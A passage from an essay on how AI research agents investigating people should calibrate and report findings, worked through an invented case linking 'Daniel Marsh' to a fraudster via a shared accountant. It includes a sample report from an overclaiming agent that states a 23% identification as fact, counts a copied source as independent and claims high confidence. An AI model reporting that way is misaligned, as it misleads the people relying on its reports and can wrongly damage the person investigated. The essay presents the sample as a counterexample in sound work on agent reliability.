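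Testers also have to score unnecessary abstention, since an agent that never answers produces no false positives. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) did this for several search agents. ReSearch had an error score of 0.41 for answering before it had enough evidence and 0.05 for abstaining despite strong evidence. Search-R1 scored 0.23 and 0.19. Their overall scores were almost the same, 0.31 and 0.32, although ReSearch would make many more false accusations.

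*Beyond Top-K* (2026) gives a small example with 46 answerable questions and five unanswerable ones. Two systems invented no answers to the unanswerable questions. One, a simple keyword search, never abstained on an answerable question, while the other, a more elaborate agent, abstained on eight. Five questions are too few to compare error rates, but the example shows why a perfect score on unanswerable questions proves little by itself.

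The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models often fail to abstain when they are most uncertain. Until that improves, it is safer to use a fixed rule outside the model, such as one that blocks any identity claim without a matching identifier besides a name.

### From a raw match to a finding

The lender's agent can now go back to its claim that Daniel Marsh "is linked to" Peter Rudd. The figures below are again invented.

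1. Identity. The odds that D. Marsh is Daniel Marsh start at 1 to 339. Calder Storage was in Daniel Marsh's home town, which would be true of 60% of directors' own companies but only 3% of other men's, a ratio of 20. (The town was not in the agent's query.) A trade directory describes Northgate's director as having "a background in warehousing". That would appear for 50% of men who had run a warehouse firm and 10% of other haulage directors, a ratio of 5. The odds become 100 to 339, or about 23%.
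2. Sources. A business website contains the same sentence about warehousing, word for word. The agent treats it as a copy with a ratio of 1. If it had counted the website as independent, the probability would have jumped to 60%, and "unlikely" would have become "likely".
3. Comparisons. The agent compared 100 companies in Marsh's file, including Calder Storage, with 100 companies whose owners appear in fraud judgments. It found six pairs with a shared accountant. If two unrelated firms share one with a probability of 1 in 2,000, chance alone would produce five such pairs among the 10,000.
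4. The tie to Rudd. If ten of the 10,000 pairs have real business ties, and a tenth of those share an accountant, one real pair should appear beside the five accidental ones. That gives a 1 in 6 chance that Calder Storage and Rudd's company really did business. Multiplying by the 23% chance that Marsh ran Calder Storage gives about 4%.

The agent then fills in a record that someone else can check:

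| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of link | Shared accountant; no record of contact or payment |
| Evidence | 2012 notice, two sets of company accounts, one trade directory |
| Identity checks | Helen Price: same practice number in both accounts. D. Marsh: town fits, no first name or date of birth |
| Search size | 340 possible men; 10,000 pairs of companies |
| Expected by chance | Five shared accountants; the agent found six |
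| Best innocent explanation | D. Marsh is another man, and Price keeps the books of 200 firms |
| Likelihood | Same man: 23% (13–37% if the ratio for the town is 10 or 40). Business with Rudd: about 4% |
| Confidence | Low, because the ratios are rough estimates |
| What would refute it | A Calder Storage appointment record with a birth year other than 1971 |

The lender does not need to read all of that. The report itself could contain this paragraph:

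"I found no record of dealings between Daniel Marsh and Peter Rudd. A 'D. Marsh' directed Calder Storage in 2012, and its accountant also worked for Rudd's company. This D. Marsh is unlikely (about 23%) to have been Northgate's director, and there is almost no chance (about 4%) that Daniel Marsh did business with Rudd. I have low confidence in these estimates because the notice gives no first name or date of birth. Calder Storage's appointment record would probably settle who D. Marsh was."

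An overclaiming agent could write this from the same pages:

"Daniel Marsh, former director of Calder Storage, is linked to the convicted fraudster Peter Rudd through their accountant. Three sources support his warehousing past. Confidence: high."

That version presents an identification with a 23% probability as a fact. It cites three sources, but at most two are independent because one copied another, and the notice may concern a different man. It leaves out the 10,000 comparisons, so the shared accountant looks remarkable even though about five such matches would be expected by chance. "Confidence: high" could refer to the notice, the accountant or the suggestion of fraud.

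The prompt in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) instructs agents to keep each conclusion within what the sources establish and to say when the sources don't support one. Such instructions about wording are sensible, but an agent can't learn from them how often the conclusions it calls "likely" turn out to be right.

### Which of these recommendations have been tested

No experiment described here tested the whole procedure on real link analysis. Its parts have different kinds of support.

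| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| State confidence after the last search, before writing the answer | Tested on search agents, using small models |
| Correct stated confidence with known answers | Tested on a language model answering factual questions |
| Ask a reviewer to look for faults | Tested on programming agents |
| Score both wrong answers and needless abstention | Used in tests of search agents |
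| Print percentages beside verbal terms | Tested on human readers |
| Separate likelihood from confidence | Inferred from intelligence practice |
| Grade sources and information separately | Inferred from intelligence practice, where people apply the grades inconsistently |
| List innocent explanations and refuting evidence | Inferred from human practice; experiments on one formal method were discouraging |
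| Count copied sources once | Follows from probability theory; also a rule for human investigators |
| Report the number of comparisons | Follows from probability theory |

Analysis of the Epstein files needed a correction for many comparisons, and researchers are starting to use such corrections with agents as well. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies one to the hypotheses of an agent that audits other models. However, an agent can repeat the same test on a model many times, which it can't do when investigating a person.

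### False precision, ignored caveats and lost leads

An agent that reports a figure such as 23% should include a range and a list of assumptions to make the uncertainty visible. Some analysts object that such a figure suggests precision nobody has, and they are right if the agent prints the number alone, especially since stated confidence was so unreliable in the tests, including those on threat reports. Replacing the number with a vague word only hides the uncertainty. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the categories analysts use made them less accurate. Those forecasts came from people, so an agent has to show that its own numbers are as informative before it reports them to the nearest percent.

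Readers often ignore caveats, as the Shakir and Arar cases showed, and Wintle's readers got little benefit from explanations they had to click to see. The agent should therefore write the limit into the claim, so that it is hard to quote one without the other. "A D. Marsh, probably a different man, directed Calder Storage" is harder to misuse than "Marsh directed Calder Storage" with a warning at the end. If a finding would still be damaging and improbable, the agent should leave it out of the report.

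A strict reporting threshold may hide the one lead that matters. Directive 203 warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A 23% chance that Marsh once ran Calder Storage is too low to affect his loan, but it may well justify spending ten minutes to order the company's appointment record. The agent can keep such leads in a separate list for an investigator, ranked by probability, importance and the effort needed to check them. Palmieri and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for now, in which models collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.

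To keep the list of leads from becoming a second report with lower standards, each entry should include the check that would confirm or rule it out and a date for deleting it. If the appointment record shows that D. Marsh was born in 1958, the investigator should delete the lead and correct every file that repeats it, including any the lender already has.
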